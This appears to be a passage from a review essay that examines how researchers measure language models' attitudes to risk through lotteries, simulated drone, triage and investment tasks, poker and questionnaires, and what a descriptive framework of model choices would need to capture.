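A model's self-descriptions can't replace tests of its choices. When Liu, Yang and Tam asked Llama to classify the personas, it called 44% of the men and 4% of the women risk-loving. When it chose between gambles and sure amounts as those same people, the average lambda was 0.52 for men and 0.49 for women, and the exponents were almost identical. Llama's descriptions followed a gender stereotype that had hardly any effect on its choices. Steering experiments by Kocielnik and colleagues, which used games and questionnaires, supported the same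 conclusion.

### Four explanations for a cautious model

A model that takes a sure $3,000 over an 80% chance of $4,000 could have learned its caution from human text, from the preferences of people who rated its answers, from safety training, or from conventions about what a sensible answer looks like. All four explanations predict this choice, so an experimenter needs comparisons in which their predictions differ.

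| Source of caution | Comparison | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| People's choices in text | Gains and losses at high and low probabilities, before and after tuning | The base model already shows the fourfold pattern |
| Raters' preferences | Copies of one base model, tuned with ratings from cautious or bold raters | Each copy's attitude follows its raters |
| Safety training | Copies tuned on equal numbers of safety examples or unrelated examples | Only the safety examples increase caution |
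| Conventions about sensible answers | The same gamble presented as savings, as advice to a client and as points in a game | Caution is strong for savings and advice but weak for points |

Human choices don't explain well why a model would be cautious about everything, because people seek risk in two of the four cases in the fourfold pattern. But text also contains a lot of advice, such as warnings not to gamble with one's savings. A base model could learn from this what people recommend, which is often more cautious than what they do. The first and last explanations therefore overlap, and a base model's caution wouldn't by itself show that it had learned from people's choices.

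The DPO experiments show that training on preferred answers can produce almost any attitude to risk, but not that ordinary raters prefer caution. Researchers could test this by asking raters to compare answers that are equally clear and accurate but recommend different levels of risk. If the raters didn't prefer the cautious answers, this explanation would be much less plausible.

The experiments by Ouyang, Yun and Zheng are the most direct evidence on safety training, but the comparison with unrelated examples matters because any narrow training might alter a model's answers. In the 2024 version, they checked which training examples were about risk and found that only the harmlessness ones were. Training on helpfulness or honesty also made the models stake less, so warnings about danger can't be the whole explanation. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng suggest that the reward used in alignment training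 may favour safe actions, but the 2025 version describes the method as supervised fine-tuning, which has no such reward.

A habit of giving noncommittal answers could explain some of the same results. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng also had the Mistral models read companies' calls with investors and predict changes in capital spending on a scale from −1 to 1. The original model's predictions averaged 0.124, while those of the copy trained on all three qualities averaged 0.001. They interpret this as excessive caution. But a zero on this scale can mean either that the model predicted no change or that it found no relevant information in the text. Counting these answers separately would show whether the copy expected companies to invest less or had become reluctant to make a prediction.

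## Whether a model's risk attitude holds from one task to another

People who measure a model's caution with lotteries usually want to know how it will behave in other tasks. Two studies from 2026 looked for stable risk attitudes without using lotteries or a theory of gambles. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, by Sun, Min and colleagues, compared six models on a drone flight, a hospital task and an investment task. In *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, by Rong, Huang and colleagues, six models played poker. Both studies found consistent differences between models, but it is less clear that these are differences in risk attitude.

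### Separating perceived danger from the decision

Two doctors may treat the same patient differently because one thinks the patient is in more danger, or because one is more willing to take risks. A lottery with stated odds largely avoids this ambiguity. The odds in the three tasks were hidden, so Sun, Min and colleagues asked for a danger rating from 0 to 100 as well as a decision. They scored every decision from 1 (most cautious) to 5 (most aggressive).

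| Task | What the model sees | What it rates | What counts as cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone | its position on a grid with walls and hidden wind | danger of the flight, after it ends | moving up or down instead of forward when the wind blows |
| Triage | a simulated patient's changing vital signs | danger to the patient | assigning a more urgent level of care |
| Investment | recent price changes of three assets | market risk | putting less money into the most volatile asset |

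The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen3 Max and Grok 4. Each did every task 100 times under varying conditions, and 100 people did the same tasks.

The researchers then fitted an ordered logistic regression to each model's ratings and decisions in each task:

log(P(Y ≤ k) / P(Y > k)) = θₖ − βx

Y is the decision, x is the danger rating divided by 100, and k runs from 1 to 4. The left side is the logarithm of the odds that the model chooses level k or a more cautious level. The four thresholds θₖ set these odds for a rating of zero, and β determines how they change as the rating rises. For example, if β is −4, raising the rating from 50 to 75 adds 1 to the log odds. A model with a 50% chance of choosing level 2 or lower at a rating of 50 would then have a 73% chance at 75.

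The fitted formula gives the probability of each decision at each rating, and therefore the average decision. Plotted against the rating, this average forms a curve that falls as perceived danger rises. The slope parameter β measures risk sensitivity, which is how strongly decisions respond to perceived danger. The area under the curve measures risk attitude, and it equals the curve's average height because x runs from 0 to 1.

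Suppose one model's average decision falls steadily from 4 at no danger to 2 at maximum danger, while another's stays at 3 throughout. Both have an area of 3, and so the same measured attitude, but only the first is sensitive to danger. A third model, whose average falls steadily from 3 to 1, is about as sensitive as the first but more cautious, with an area of 2.

### A stable order, with one exception

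Most of the models behaved consistently within a task. When they faced the same conditions repeatedly and gave similar danger ratings, each made its most common decision between 88% and nearly 100% of the time, averaged over the three tasks. Grok 4 was less consistent, at 80% overall and 66% in triage.

The next table lists the models in order of their measured attitude, with the most cautious on the left.

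| Task | Most cautious | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth | Most aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 | Gemini 3 Pro | Qwen3 Max | GPT-5.2 | Grok 4 |
| Triage and investment | Grok 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 | Gemini 3 Pro | Qwen3 Max | GPT-5.2 |

Five of the six models kept the same order, from most cautious to most aggressive, in all three tasks. The sixth, Grok 4, was the most aggressive in the drone task and the most cautious in triage and investment. Across all six models, the rank correlation is 1 between triage and investment and 0.33 between the drone task and either of them, a value that chance could easily produce with so few models. The models' order by risk sensitivity changed much more from task to task.

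The headline result is a Kendall's W of 1 (p = 0.017), calculated without Grok 4. Kendall's W measures agreement among several rankings on a scale from 0 to 1. Including Grok 4 lowers W to about 0.62 and raises the p-value to about 0.10.

Chance is still a poor explanation for the result. If the three rankings were random, the probability that some five of the six models would keep the same order in all three would be at most 1 in 2,400. Excluding Grok 4 matters more for how widely the conclusion applies. Its flying suggested that it would be the boldest investor of the six, but it was the most cautious. The study gives no way to predict which new models will behave like Grok 4.

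#### What else could keep the order stable?

A consistent way of using the rating scale could produce the same result. Suppose two models always assign the same patient to urgency level 3, but one rates the danger at 50 and the other at 70. The second will look more aggressive because it makes the same decision at a higher stated danger. A model that gives high ratings in every task could therefore rank as aggressive in every task.

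The method works only if a rating of 70 means the same thing for every model. The researchers could check this by comparing the models' decisions under identical conditions, without using the ratings. If the order of the models stayed the same, that would be better evidence of a shared risk attitude.

The area under the curve also covers the whole range from 0 to 100, including ratings a model may rarely have given, where the curve depends more on the regression formula than on the model's decisions. The averaging also treats the step from level 1 to level 2 as equal to the step from level 4 to level 5, although the regression uses only the order of the levels.

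In the drone task, the researchers count moves up or down as corrections for the wind, but the wind pushes the drone left or right, which these moves can't undo. They mainly help the drone get around walls, so a flight with many walls could look both more dangerous and more cautiously flown, whatever the model's attitude to risk. The model also rates the danger after reading a summary of its collisions and remaining battery, so flying badly may raise the rating.

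These problems make Grok 4's reversal hard to interpret. Grok 4 may have had a different risk attitude in the drone task, or it may just have steered differently. Excluding the drone task would remove the exception but leave only two tasks.

Triage has the opposite problem, because the labels partly determine the right answer. Level 1 means a patient needs immediate life-saving treatment, and level 5 means the patient isn't urgent. A model that rates a patient's danger at 95 and chooses level 1 may only be applying these definitions. The task also penalises underestimating urgency more than overestimating it. A low score may therefore reflect familiarity with triage rather than risk aversion.

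#### Are models less varied than people?

Sun, Min and colleagues report that people's attitudes to risk ranged from strongly cautious to strongly aggressive, while the models' attitudes fell within a narrow band. The researchers suggest that training on human feedback averages out people's different attitudes.

Some of this difference comes from comparing 6 models with 100 people. The range of six random draws from a bell-shaped distribution is, on average, about half the range of 100 draws. People also had at most 15 minutes for each task. If they completed far fewer trials than the models, their individual scores would be noisier and therefore more spread out.

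The models also had no assigned personalities, so the narrow band describes how they behave by default, not the full range of attitudes they can show. In the experiment by Hartley and colleagues, GPT-4o became cautious or reckless depending on the role it received. The study that found the narrow band included no base models, so its results don't show whether training on human feedback narrowed the range.

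### Six models at the poker table

Researchers can use poker to observe many risky decisions without asking for ratings. In Texas hold'em, each player receives two private cards. Two players make forced bets, the small blind and the big blind, and everyone then decides whether to fold, match the current bet or raise it. The first shared cards appear only after this round.

Rong and colleagues measured participation and proactiveness in this opening round. Participation is the share of hands in which a model voluntarily puts chips into the pot, and proactiveness is the share in which it raises. A model that folds most hands scores low on both, while one that enters often but only matches other players' bets scores high on participation alone.

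Each table had six seats, filled by copies of the same model in self-play and by six different models in mixed play. Each setting ran for 30 sessions of 100 hands, with 1,000 chips per player and blinds of 5 and 10.

In self-play, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek V4 Pro entered about 18% to 23% of hands and raised in about 6% to 15%. GPT-5.4 entered about 45% and raised in about 21%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro were in between. These differences were larger than the variation between sessions with the same model.

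Changing the opponents made no statistically significant difference to how four of the models played. GPT-5.4 entered and raised more often in mixed play, and Gemini did both less often, so the gap between these two extremes widened.

#### Higher stakes and fewer chips

The researchers then raised the big blind from 10 to 50, 100 and 200 chips in self-play, while each player still had 1,000 chips. The table shows how much participation and proactiveness changed with each step, in percentage points, and the share of hands each model won at the original stakes.

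| Model | Participation, change per step | Proactiveness, change per step | Hands won, self-play | Hands won, mixed play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.3 | −0.1 | 16.7% | 8.1% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | −2.2 | −0.8 | 17.0% | 12.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | −3.9 | −2.5 | 16.9% | 12.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −4.8 | −3.1 | 16.8% | 19.2% |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | −4.7 | −2.2 | 17.2% | 18.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | −2.3 | −3.7 | 17.2% | 30.8% |

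Over the three steps, Claude's participation fell by about 14 percentage points. GPT-5.4's fell by only about 7 points, but its rate of raising fell by about 11. Gemini barely changed.

In another test, only one player had fewer chips, either 500 or 100, while the others kept 1,000. MiMo's participation fell the most, and Claude and DeepSeek also entered noticeably fewer hands. GPT-5.4 kept entering often but raised less when it had 100 chips. Gemini again changed little. These results are less certain because each condition had only 10 runs.

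None of this necessarily shows that the models became more risk averse. Raising the big blind from 10 to 200 while keeping 1,000 chips reduces a player's stack from 100 big blinds to 5, and good strategy depends on stack size. A player who folds every hand also loses chips faster, because they pay both blinds once every six hands, losing 15 chips at the lowest stakes and 300 at the highest. The prompt also told the models to consider stack sizes, so some of the adjustment may simply follow that instruction.

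The short-stack test doesn't show how models respond to losses either. Prospect theory would predict more gambling if a player saw 100 chips as a loss from an earlier 1,000. But the game description gave only the current number of chips, without suggesting that the player had lost any.

#### Is aggressive poker risk-seeking?

GPT-5.4, the most aggressive model in mixed play, also won the most hands. It may therefore have entered more hands because it estimated that doing so would be profitable, not because it was risk-seeking.

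Suppose a poker player's only remaining opponents are the two who posted the blinds of 5 and 10 chips. The player can raise to 25 and win those 15 chips if both fold. Even if the player lost all 25 chips whenever either opponent didn't fold, the raise would be profitable on average as long as both folded more than 62.5% of the time. If each opponent independently folds 80% of hands, both will fold 64% of the time. A risk-neutral player would then raise with almost any cards, and the measure would count the raise as aggression.

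The number of hands won doesn't show whether GPT-5.4 played well. A winning hand earned it 130 chips on average, or about 4,000 chips per 100 hands, but these figures leave out the chips it lost in other hands. A player who enters more hands may also lose more often. GPT-5.4's average profit or loss over all hands would be more informative. Rong and colleagues say they did not use their outcome measures to rank poker skill.

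Skill and risk attitude are also hard to separate in research on people. Olschewski, Rieskamp and Hertwig (2023), in *The link between cognitive abilities and risk preference depends on measurement*, found no average correlation between cognitive ability and risk-taking in behavioural tasks. But the results varied widely between tasks, partly because of how each task presented the choices. An experimenter could separate skill from risk attitude in poker by offering models single decisions with known odds of winning and checking whether the aggressive ones still accept bets that lose money on average.

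#### Do the two studies agree about the models?

Both studies included models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and Qwen. OpenAI's model was the most aggressive of the five in both. Anthropic's was the most cautious in the drone, triage and investment tasks, but in poker it entered more hands than Google's, DeepSeek's or Qwen's.

The poker study used newer versions of the models, so the comparison doesn't directly test whether risk attitude carries over from one task to another. Anthropic could have changed Claude's attitude between Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6. Still, the comparison gives little reason to expect a developer's model to keep its rank in a new kind of task. A simple test would be to give the same versions both sets of tasks.

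### How consistent are people?

People's risk attitudes on one measure are also a weak predictor of their attitudes on another. Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, combined data on 358 measures of risk preference from 579,114 respondents. The average correlation between two measures was 0.17. Behavioural measures, such as lotteries and simulated balloon-pumping, correlated with each other at 0.20 on average, but at only about 0.1 or less with people's statements about their willingness to take risks. *An investigation of the convergent validity and test–retest reliability* cites 0.5 as the minimum correlation for two measures meant to capture the same thing.

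Unreliable measures explain part of this. A task that gives a different result each time can't agree closely with anything else, and the highest correlation to expect between two measures is roughly

√(reliability of the first × reliability of the second)

The average reliability was 0.61 for stated willingness to take risks and 0.25 for behavioural measures, which limits the correlation between the two to about 0.39. The actual correlations are far lower. Bagaïni and colleagues also found that differences in reliability explained less than 1% of the variation in how well measures agreed.

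A general risk attitude can exist even when results from individual tasks agree poorly. *Brain–Behavior Associations for Risk Taking Depend on the Measures Used* draws on an analysis of 39 measures that found a general factor of risk preference, along with seven narrower ones for areas such as health, traffic and lotteries. The general factor accounted for 61% of the explained variation. People's scores on it correlated at 0.85 with their scores six months later, although many individual tasks were much less reliable.

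By this standard, the perfect rank agreement between triage and investment is surprisingly high. The models may have more consistent attitudes than people, partly because they answered each task 100 times. But both tasks asked for danger ratings on the same scale, so a shared rating habit is a serious alternative explanation. The data from the 100 human participants could help separate the two, because if people's ranks also agreed unusually well across these tasks, the method would probably be responsible.

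### Questionnaire answers and choices

Asking a model about its attitude to risk would take much less computation than having it play hundreds of hands of poker. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) tested whether answers to questionnaires on personality and self-regulation predict behaviour in 12 instruction-tuned models. One behavioural task was the Columbia Card Task, in which the player decides how many of 32 cards to turn over, knowing that good cards bring rewards and bad ones penalties.

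Across all the tasks, only about 24% of the links between traits and behaviour were statistically significant. Of those, 52% were in the direction that research on people predicts, close to the 50% expected by chance. But questions about being outgoing or organised are an indirect way to predict risk-taking, and they predict specific behaviour poorly in people too.

Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, asked 11 models more directly about their intentions in the card game, for example whether they meant to turn over cards carefully. The models' answers correlated with their play at 0.22 when the questions and the game were in the same conversation and at 0.12 when they were in separate ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. General personality scores did not predict play. The paper gives about 0.47 as the typical correlation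 between people's intentions and their behaviour, but that figure covers many kinds of behaviour.

The models' inconsistency limited how well their stated intentions could predict their play. With the settings held constant, intentions correlated at 0.23 between the two kinds of conversation, and play at 0.41. If these figures are treated as reliabilities, the correlation between intentions and play could reach at most about 0.31. The observed correlation of 0.12 is still low by comparison, but even a perfect questionnaire couldn't have done much better with answers this changeable.

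The researchers also looked for these correlations only within each model, as they varied the system prompt, the randomness settings and the wording of the questions. A positive correlation means that a model plays more cautiously under the settings where it states more cautious intentions. It doesn't show whether models that describe themselves as cautious play more cautiously than other models, which is what a buyer would want to know. That would require comparing average answers and average play across many models.

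Everyday risk questionnaires are also hard to apply to language models. A person who rates how likely they are to go skydiving can draw on memories of similar decisions, which Bagaïni and colleagues suggest may help explain why people's self-reports are more reliable than their behaviour in short tasks. A model that starts a new conversation has no such memories and will never go skydiving, so there is no past or future behaviour to compare its answer with.

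#### Changing one without the other

The low correlations might arise only because questionnaires and games are very different prompts. To reduce this problem, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues steered the activations of four open models in the same way during questionnaires and during the card and balloon games. Steering along directions built from the models' own decisions had already changed how they played but not how they answered questionnaires.

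Directions built from descriptions of people did the reverse, clearly shifting self-descriptions on questionnaires in 31 of 40 comparisons but having no clear effect on play in any of another 40. Some of these directions came from descriptions of a thrill-seeker or a risky investor, and others from descriptions of a general personality that people associate with risk-taking.

Directions built from instructions to, for example, turn over as many cards as possible seemed to affect both play and questionnaire answers. They clearly changed play in 11 of 16 comparisons and questionnaire answers in 24 of 32. But much of the effect on play came from superficial features, especially the association with larger quantities. After the researchers removed these features, only 32% of that effect remained.

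The researchers also combined a direction that affected play with one that affected questionnaire answers. When they reversed one of the two, stated and actual risk-taking moved opposite ways in 69% to 89% of cases, depending on the model. In those cases, a safety check based only on the questionnaire would have mistaken an increase in actual risk-taking for a decrease, or the reverse.

Deliberately steering a model doesn't show how often its questionnaire answers and its choices differ in ordinary use. Training can also change both together, as it did in the models that Betley and colleagues trained on risky choices. So a questionnaire may detect a change in risk attitude after one kind of training and miss it after another. Before relying on a questionnaire, a developer would need to compare the model's answers with its choices in the task it will perform.

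## What a new descriptive framework would have to capture

A developer can't test a model on every decision it will make, so a descriptive framework would help by predicting untested choices from tested ones. The table compares the main experiments whose results such a framework would have to explain.

| Experiment | Task | Answer format | Models | Human comparison | Departure found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
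| Liu, Geng and colleagues | predicting choices in 9,831 pairs of gambles | immediate or step by step | 5 | recorded choices | predictions too close to expected value after reasoning |
| Zhu, Yan and Griffiths | gambles over $0, $50 and $100 | one letter | 1 | none | map of preferences resembled neither human theory |
| Payne | written scenarios with gains or losses | choice with explanation | 5 | none | losses increased risk-taking in some scenarios and reduced it in others |
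| Wang, Lin and colleagues | 35 pairs of lotteries | one letter, no reasoning | 5 in the main fit | published parameters | fit changed when phrases replaced percentages |
| *Mind the (DH) Gap!* | three pairs of gambles | letter, with or without explanation | 20 | 360 people | reasoning models near expected value, conversational models sensitive to order |
| Huang, Chen and colleagues | St. Petersburg game | a bid | 28 | earlier research | many models apparently bid more for a worse game |
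| Wang, Li and Chen | lotteries and a questionnaire | short answer | 6 | questionnaire norms | standard formulas fitted tuned models better than base models |
| Mikaelson and colleagues | a gamble against sure amounts | choices | 6 in the test of stakes | earlier research | caution rose with the stakes in four models |
| *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* | drone, triage and investment | danger rating and decision | 6 | 100 people | Grok 4 was boldest in one task and most cautious in two |

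Only three of the nine experiments compared models with people who faced the same choices. In the other six, people given the same choices as the models might also have departed from the human theories. No model was tested in all nine, so we don't know whether any single model would show every departure.

### Perceived odds, attitude and noise

A framework needs separate terms for misjudged probabilities, unusual attitudes to risk and inconsistency, because any of them can produce an odd choice. The lottery fits showed that inconsistency can look like risk aversion when the choice rule has no decisiveness parameter.

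A new framework may need more than one decisiveness parameter per model. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, GPT-4.1's estimated decisiveness was far higher for gains than for losses when the prompt stated the odds. When the prompt listed past payoffs instead, the estimates were 0.01 for gains and 39 for losses. Taken literally, these estimates mean that GPT-4.1 chose almost at random between losses when it saw the odds, and between gains when it saw past payoffs. More likely, they reflect something that the formulas left out, such as the order of the options.

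Noise can also enter before the choice, when a model judges how dangerous a situation is. In *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, the researchers measured how much each model's danger ratings varied under identical conditions. In the drone task, the standard deviation of Qwen3 Max's ratings was about half their average, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's ratings didn't vary at all. Yet at similar ratings, Qwen3 Max made the same decision every time. Its judgment of danger was noisy, but its decisions weren't. (Another possibility is that the rating had little to do with the decision.)

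Conversational models choose differently when they are shown past payoffs than when they are told the odds. If this is only because they miscount the payoffs, a framework can use the same attitude to risk for both formats and add an error in the estimated odds. Otherwise, it needs a separate attitude for each format, which would make it much less useful.

### Position and wording

Human theories describe a choice by its amounts and probabilities alone. For many conversational models, a framework must also include features of the prompt. The simplest addition is a bonus for whichever option comes first:

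P(gamble) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(D + b))) if the gamble comes first

P(gamble) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(D − b))) if it comes second

D is how much more the gamble is worth than the sure amount, multiplied by decisiveness, and b is the bonus. If the options are equally good and b is 1, the model takes the gamble 73% of the time when it comes first and 27% when it comes second. If D is 3 and b is still 1, the figures are 98% and 88%. The bonus matters much less when one option is clearly better, which agrees with Buchanan and Foster's finding that irrelevant changes mostly affect close choices.

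A framework that added a term like b for every feature of wording would soon become a list of corrections. Each term should have to predict results it was not fitted to. For example, an experimenter could estimate b from gambles for $100 and check whether it predicts the effect of order in gambles for $5,000.

### An illustration of switching

A model may also calculate the expected value in some answers and respond from learned habits in others. The example below uses invented numbers to show what happens when a theory doesn't account for this.

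Suppose a model chooses between a sure $3,000 and an 80% chance of $3,800, which is worth $3,040 on average. In 30% of its answers, it calculates the expected values and takes the gamble. In the other 70%, it follows the logistic rule with a position bonus of 1 and a D of −0.8, which favors the sure amount.

| Answers | Takes the gamble when listed first | Takes the gamble when listed second | Average |
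|---|---|---|---|
| With calculation (30%) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Without calculation (70%) | 55.0% | 14.2% | 35% |
| All | 68.5% | 39.9% | 54% |

The model clearly prefers the sure amount in most of its answers, but an experimenter who sees only the average of 54% would conclude that it slightly prefers the gamble.

Adding a term for position doesn't solve the problem. A logistic rule with a position bonus but no switching can reproduce the 68.5% and 39.9% exactly, with a D of about 0.18 and a bonus of about 0.59, but it still gets the direction of the preference wrong.

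A small change to the gamble lets the experimenter determine all three unknowns, which the two percentages alone can't do. If the prize falls from $3,800 to $3,700, the expected value falls to $2,960, and calculation now favours the sure amount. The value difference in the other answers should barely change. The model would therefore take the gamble 38.5% of the time when it comes first and 9.9% when it comes second. Both figures are 30 percentage points lower than before, so the model calculates 30% of the time. Dividing them by 0.7 gives 55.0% and 14.2%, which yield the D of −0.8 and the bonus of 1. Experiments with only a few, widely spaced gambles can't detect such a jump.

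A model can switch like this between runs only if it writes something before it answers. If it answers immediately, the prompt fixes the probability of each letter, and no random step comes first that could change which route it takes. It could still calculate only for some gambles, such as those with numbers that are easy to multiply. The models that bid little for the full St. Petersburg game but the exact expected value for the capped one may have done this.

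Written reasoning could provide a second way to measure the switching. According to *Large language models accurately identify decision reasons in verbal reports*, the reasons that language models identified in people's accounts of their risky choices predicted new choices at least as well as prospect theory did. Researchers could similarly sort a model's reasoning traces by whether the model compares expected values or appeals to safety. A trace may not reflect what determined the answer, so researchers would need to check the sorting against the jump in choices.

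### Stakes and wealth

Several 2026 models gave up a larger share of expected value at $10 million than at $10. Bernoulli's logarithmic utility can explain this if it applies to total wealth instead of to the payoff alone, but prospect theory's power function can't. GPT-5.6 Sol gave up about 0% at $10 and 8% at $10 million, which matches someone with logarithmic utility who already has about $6 million. Claude Opus 5 gave up about 5% and 15%, while someone with logarithmic utility who already has $15 would give up 5% and 13%.

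There are only two points per model, and a formula with one adjustable number can easily come close to both. Intermediate stakes would be a better test. With $15 of wealth, the logarithmic chooser would already give up 13% at $1,000, while one with $6 million would give up almost nothing. It's also odd to attribute $15 to one model and $6 million to another, since neither has any money. A framework would have to specify what to treat as wealth, such as an amount in the prompt or the finances of a typical user.

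It would also have to specify whether a model adds that amount to the payoffs. A pair of questions from Kahneman and Tversky tests this. In the first, you receive $1,000 and then choose between a sure $500 more and an even chance of another $1,000. In the second, you receive $2,000 and then choose between losing $500 for certain and an even chance of losing $1,000. Both questions offer the same final results: $1,500 for certain, or an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000. Most people take the sure amount in the first question and the gamble in the second, whereas a chooser who cared only about total wealth would choose the same way in both.

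### Differences between models

Bini, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, gave questions like these to 12 models from four developers. Six of the questions tested preferences. Anthropic's Claude 2 answered one of these as most people do, while the newer but small Claude 3 Haiku did so on three and the larger Claude 3 Opus on four. Ten other questions tested beliefs, such as what a piece of evidence implies. Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro answered two of these correctly, Gemini 1.5 Flash answered five, and Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten.

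More capable models therefore became better at judging evidence, while their preferences moved further from expected utility theory. Six questions is a small sample, and these models came out before reasoning models, which mostly follow expected value. Still, the result is evidence against a framework in which greater capability always moves a model towards expected value. Bini and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback makes preferences more human-like, but they didn't test this explanation. They also found that telling a model to act as a rational investor who uses expected utility theory made its answers more rational, so the framework should include instructions as an input.

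In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, larger open models generally resembled both people and an expected-value maximiser more than smaller ones did. This could mean that larger models answer less erratically, because random noise lowers a model's correlation with both. Researchers could test this with a framework that separates noise from attitude to risk.

A table of parameters for every model would describe these differences without explaining them, and it would be out of date as soon as a developer released a new version. A good framework would predict at least some of the parameters from what is known about a model. For example, it might predict that a model calculates a larger share of its answers after mathematical training.

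### What existing theories can already do

The easiest alternative is to keep the human theories and refit their parameters to each model. These theories have few parameters, and researchers can compare the estimates with those for people. In the experiment by Marks and Vollberg, prospect theory outperformed the other theories they compared for eight of nine models. Adding a position bonus may fix some of its failures elsewhere, so researchers should try that before replacing the whole theory.

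A good fit doesn't show that a language model shares people's attitudes, because the fitted parameters may be far from human ones, as Qwen2.5 7B's were. With too few gambles, very different parameters can also fit equally well.

Expected value has no parameters to fit, yet it predicts most of reasoning models' choices between simple gambles, so any richer framework should have to improve on it for these models. But this rule makes no prediction when two options have the same expected value, as in all of Payne's scenarios, and it can't explain why caution rises with the stakes.

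### Predicting choices with a neural network

Another option is to train a neural network to predict choices without giving it a theory. *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (Bourgin, 2019) attributed the limited success of machine learning in this field mainly to a lack of data, because noisy human choices require very large samples. The choices13k dataset, with more than 240,000 human judgments, was a response to this problem.

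*Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making* (Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues, 2021) compared a series of increasingly flexible networks on 9,831 of these problems. Each network was constrained by the assumptions of one kind of theory, but could learn the curves that best fit the data within those constraints. The table shows how often four of the networks correctly predicted the more popular gamble in problems they weren't trained on.

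| Theory | What it can learn | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | one utility curve | 81.41% |
| Prospect theory | one utility curve and one probability weighting curve | 82.33% |
| Mixture of theories | two of each curve, and when to use them | 84.15% |
| Unconstrained network | anything about both gambles | 84.81% |

The unconstrained network shows roughly how well any theory could predict the choices, but it doesn't explain them. Peterson and colleagues examined where simpler theories predicted less accurately than the network, and then built the mixture. The mixture combines utility curves and probability-weighting curves, and how much each curve counts depends on both gambles. If every outcome of one gamble is better than every outcome of the other, the mixture doesn't use the curves and predicts a fixed chance of choosing the worse gamble. One of the learned utility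 curves shows loss aversion, and one of the weighting curves inflates small probabilities.

So people's choices also seem to require some form of switching, and a mixture for language models would depart less from human theories than it might appear to. The same procedure could work for language models if the network also received the order of the options and the wording. The amount of data also affects which theory predicts better. With as little data as earlier human experiments had, the 1992 version of prospect theory predicted better than the simpler version, but with more data it did slightly worse. Experiments with three or 35 pairs of lotteries may therefore lead researchers to the wrong theory.

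Neural networks have also predicted human choices well in settings other than gambling. In *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning*, Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025) trained one on more than 90,000 human decisions in over 2,400 two-player games, and it predicted choices more accurately than leading theories.

Data is much less of an obstacle for language models, because a researcher can ask one model thousands of questions in a day. But a pure predictor is also less valuable, because anyone who wants to know what an available model will choose can just ask it. A network that imitates the model's answers would be useful mainly as a benchmark for simpler theories, or if it could predict the choices of a version that doesn't exist yet. Centaur has a different purpose, since it was trained on human data to predict what people choose.

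### Assigning a utility to every outcome

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, took an approach that makes no assumptions about gains, losses or probabilities. They asked 23 models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They then gave each outcome a utility that varies randomly around an average:

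P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Here μ is an outcome's average utility, σ measures how much that utility varies, and Φ turns the result into a probability using the bell curve. If the averages differ by 1 and both σs are 1, the model chooses the better outcome 76% of the time. If both σs are 3, it does so only 59% of the time. The formula therefore separates noise from value, and gives each outcome its own noise level instead of using one for the whole model.

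The probability that three outcomes formed a cycle (A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A) fell below 1% in the largest models. If a model chose between each pair by tossing a coin, the probability would be 25%, because two of the eight possible sets of answers are cycles. This is good evidence that large models' choices follow a ranking, at least when the questions are asked in one way.

To deal with order effects, Mazeika and colleagues asked about each pair in both orders and combined the answers. If a model has only a simple position bonus, combining the answers makes its preferences look weaker but doesn't reverse them. If there is switching as well, combining the answers can reverse them, as in the illustration, where the average was 54%. A model that always answered "A" would seem indifferent between all the outcomes.

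The formula also can't predict choices involving a gamble the model hasn't seen, because every new outcome needs its own μ and σ. A new framework would have to relate a gamble's utility to its payoffs and probabilities. One possibility, which Mazeika and colleagues examine separately, is that a gamble's utility equals the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' utilities. This is expected utility theory, which can't describe the choices of Allais's subjects or of a model that chooses as they did.

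### Perhaps there is no preference to describe

Many researchers doubt that models have stable preferences. They think a model reproduces whatever kind of answer its training text makes likely after a particular prompt. Mazeika and colleagues present their results as evidence against this view, but other experiments support it. Gemma's two maps of preferences differed, and some models' St. Petersburg bids were inconsistent.

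If this view is right, estimates from one format should predict choices in another poorly. An experimenter could test this by fitting a framework to choices with percentages and using it to predict choices with past payoffs, phrases and prices. If a framework with one set of attitudes for all formats predicted no better than a rule that ignored the model's earlier choices, the sceptics would have a strong case.

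What a framework has to capture may depend on the model. Frontier reasoning models follow expected value whether they see stated odds or past payoffs, so their choices between simple gambles are stable across the two formats. When a model's choices do depend on the prompt, a framework can still describe them if the dependence is regular. For example, adding the same bonus to whichever gamble appears in a given position improves predictions, even though the bonus doesn't reflect a preference between gambles.

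### Predicting new gambles, formats and versions

A framework with all these terms would almost certainly fit existing data better than prospect theory does, because it has more parameters to adjust. Researchers should therefore test it on choices they did not use to fit it. Predicting choices between new gambles is the easiest such test. Predicting choices in new formats is harder, because the framework has to account for the effects of wording. Predicting the choices of new model versions is harder still, but it matters most to anyone deciding whether to replace one version with another.

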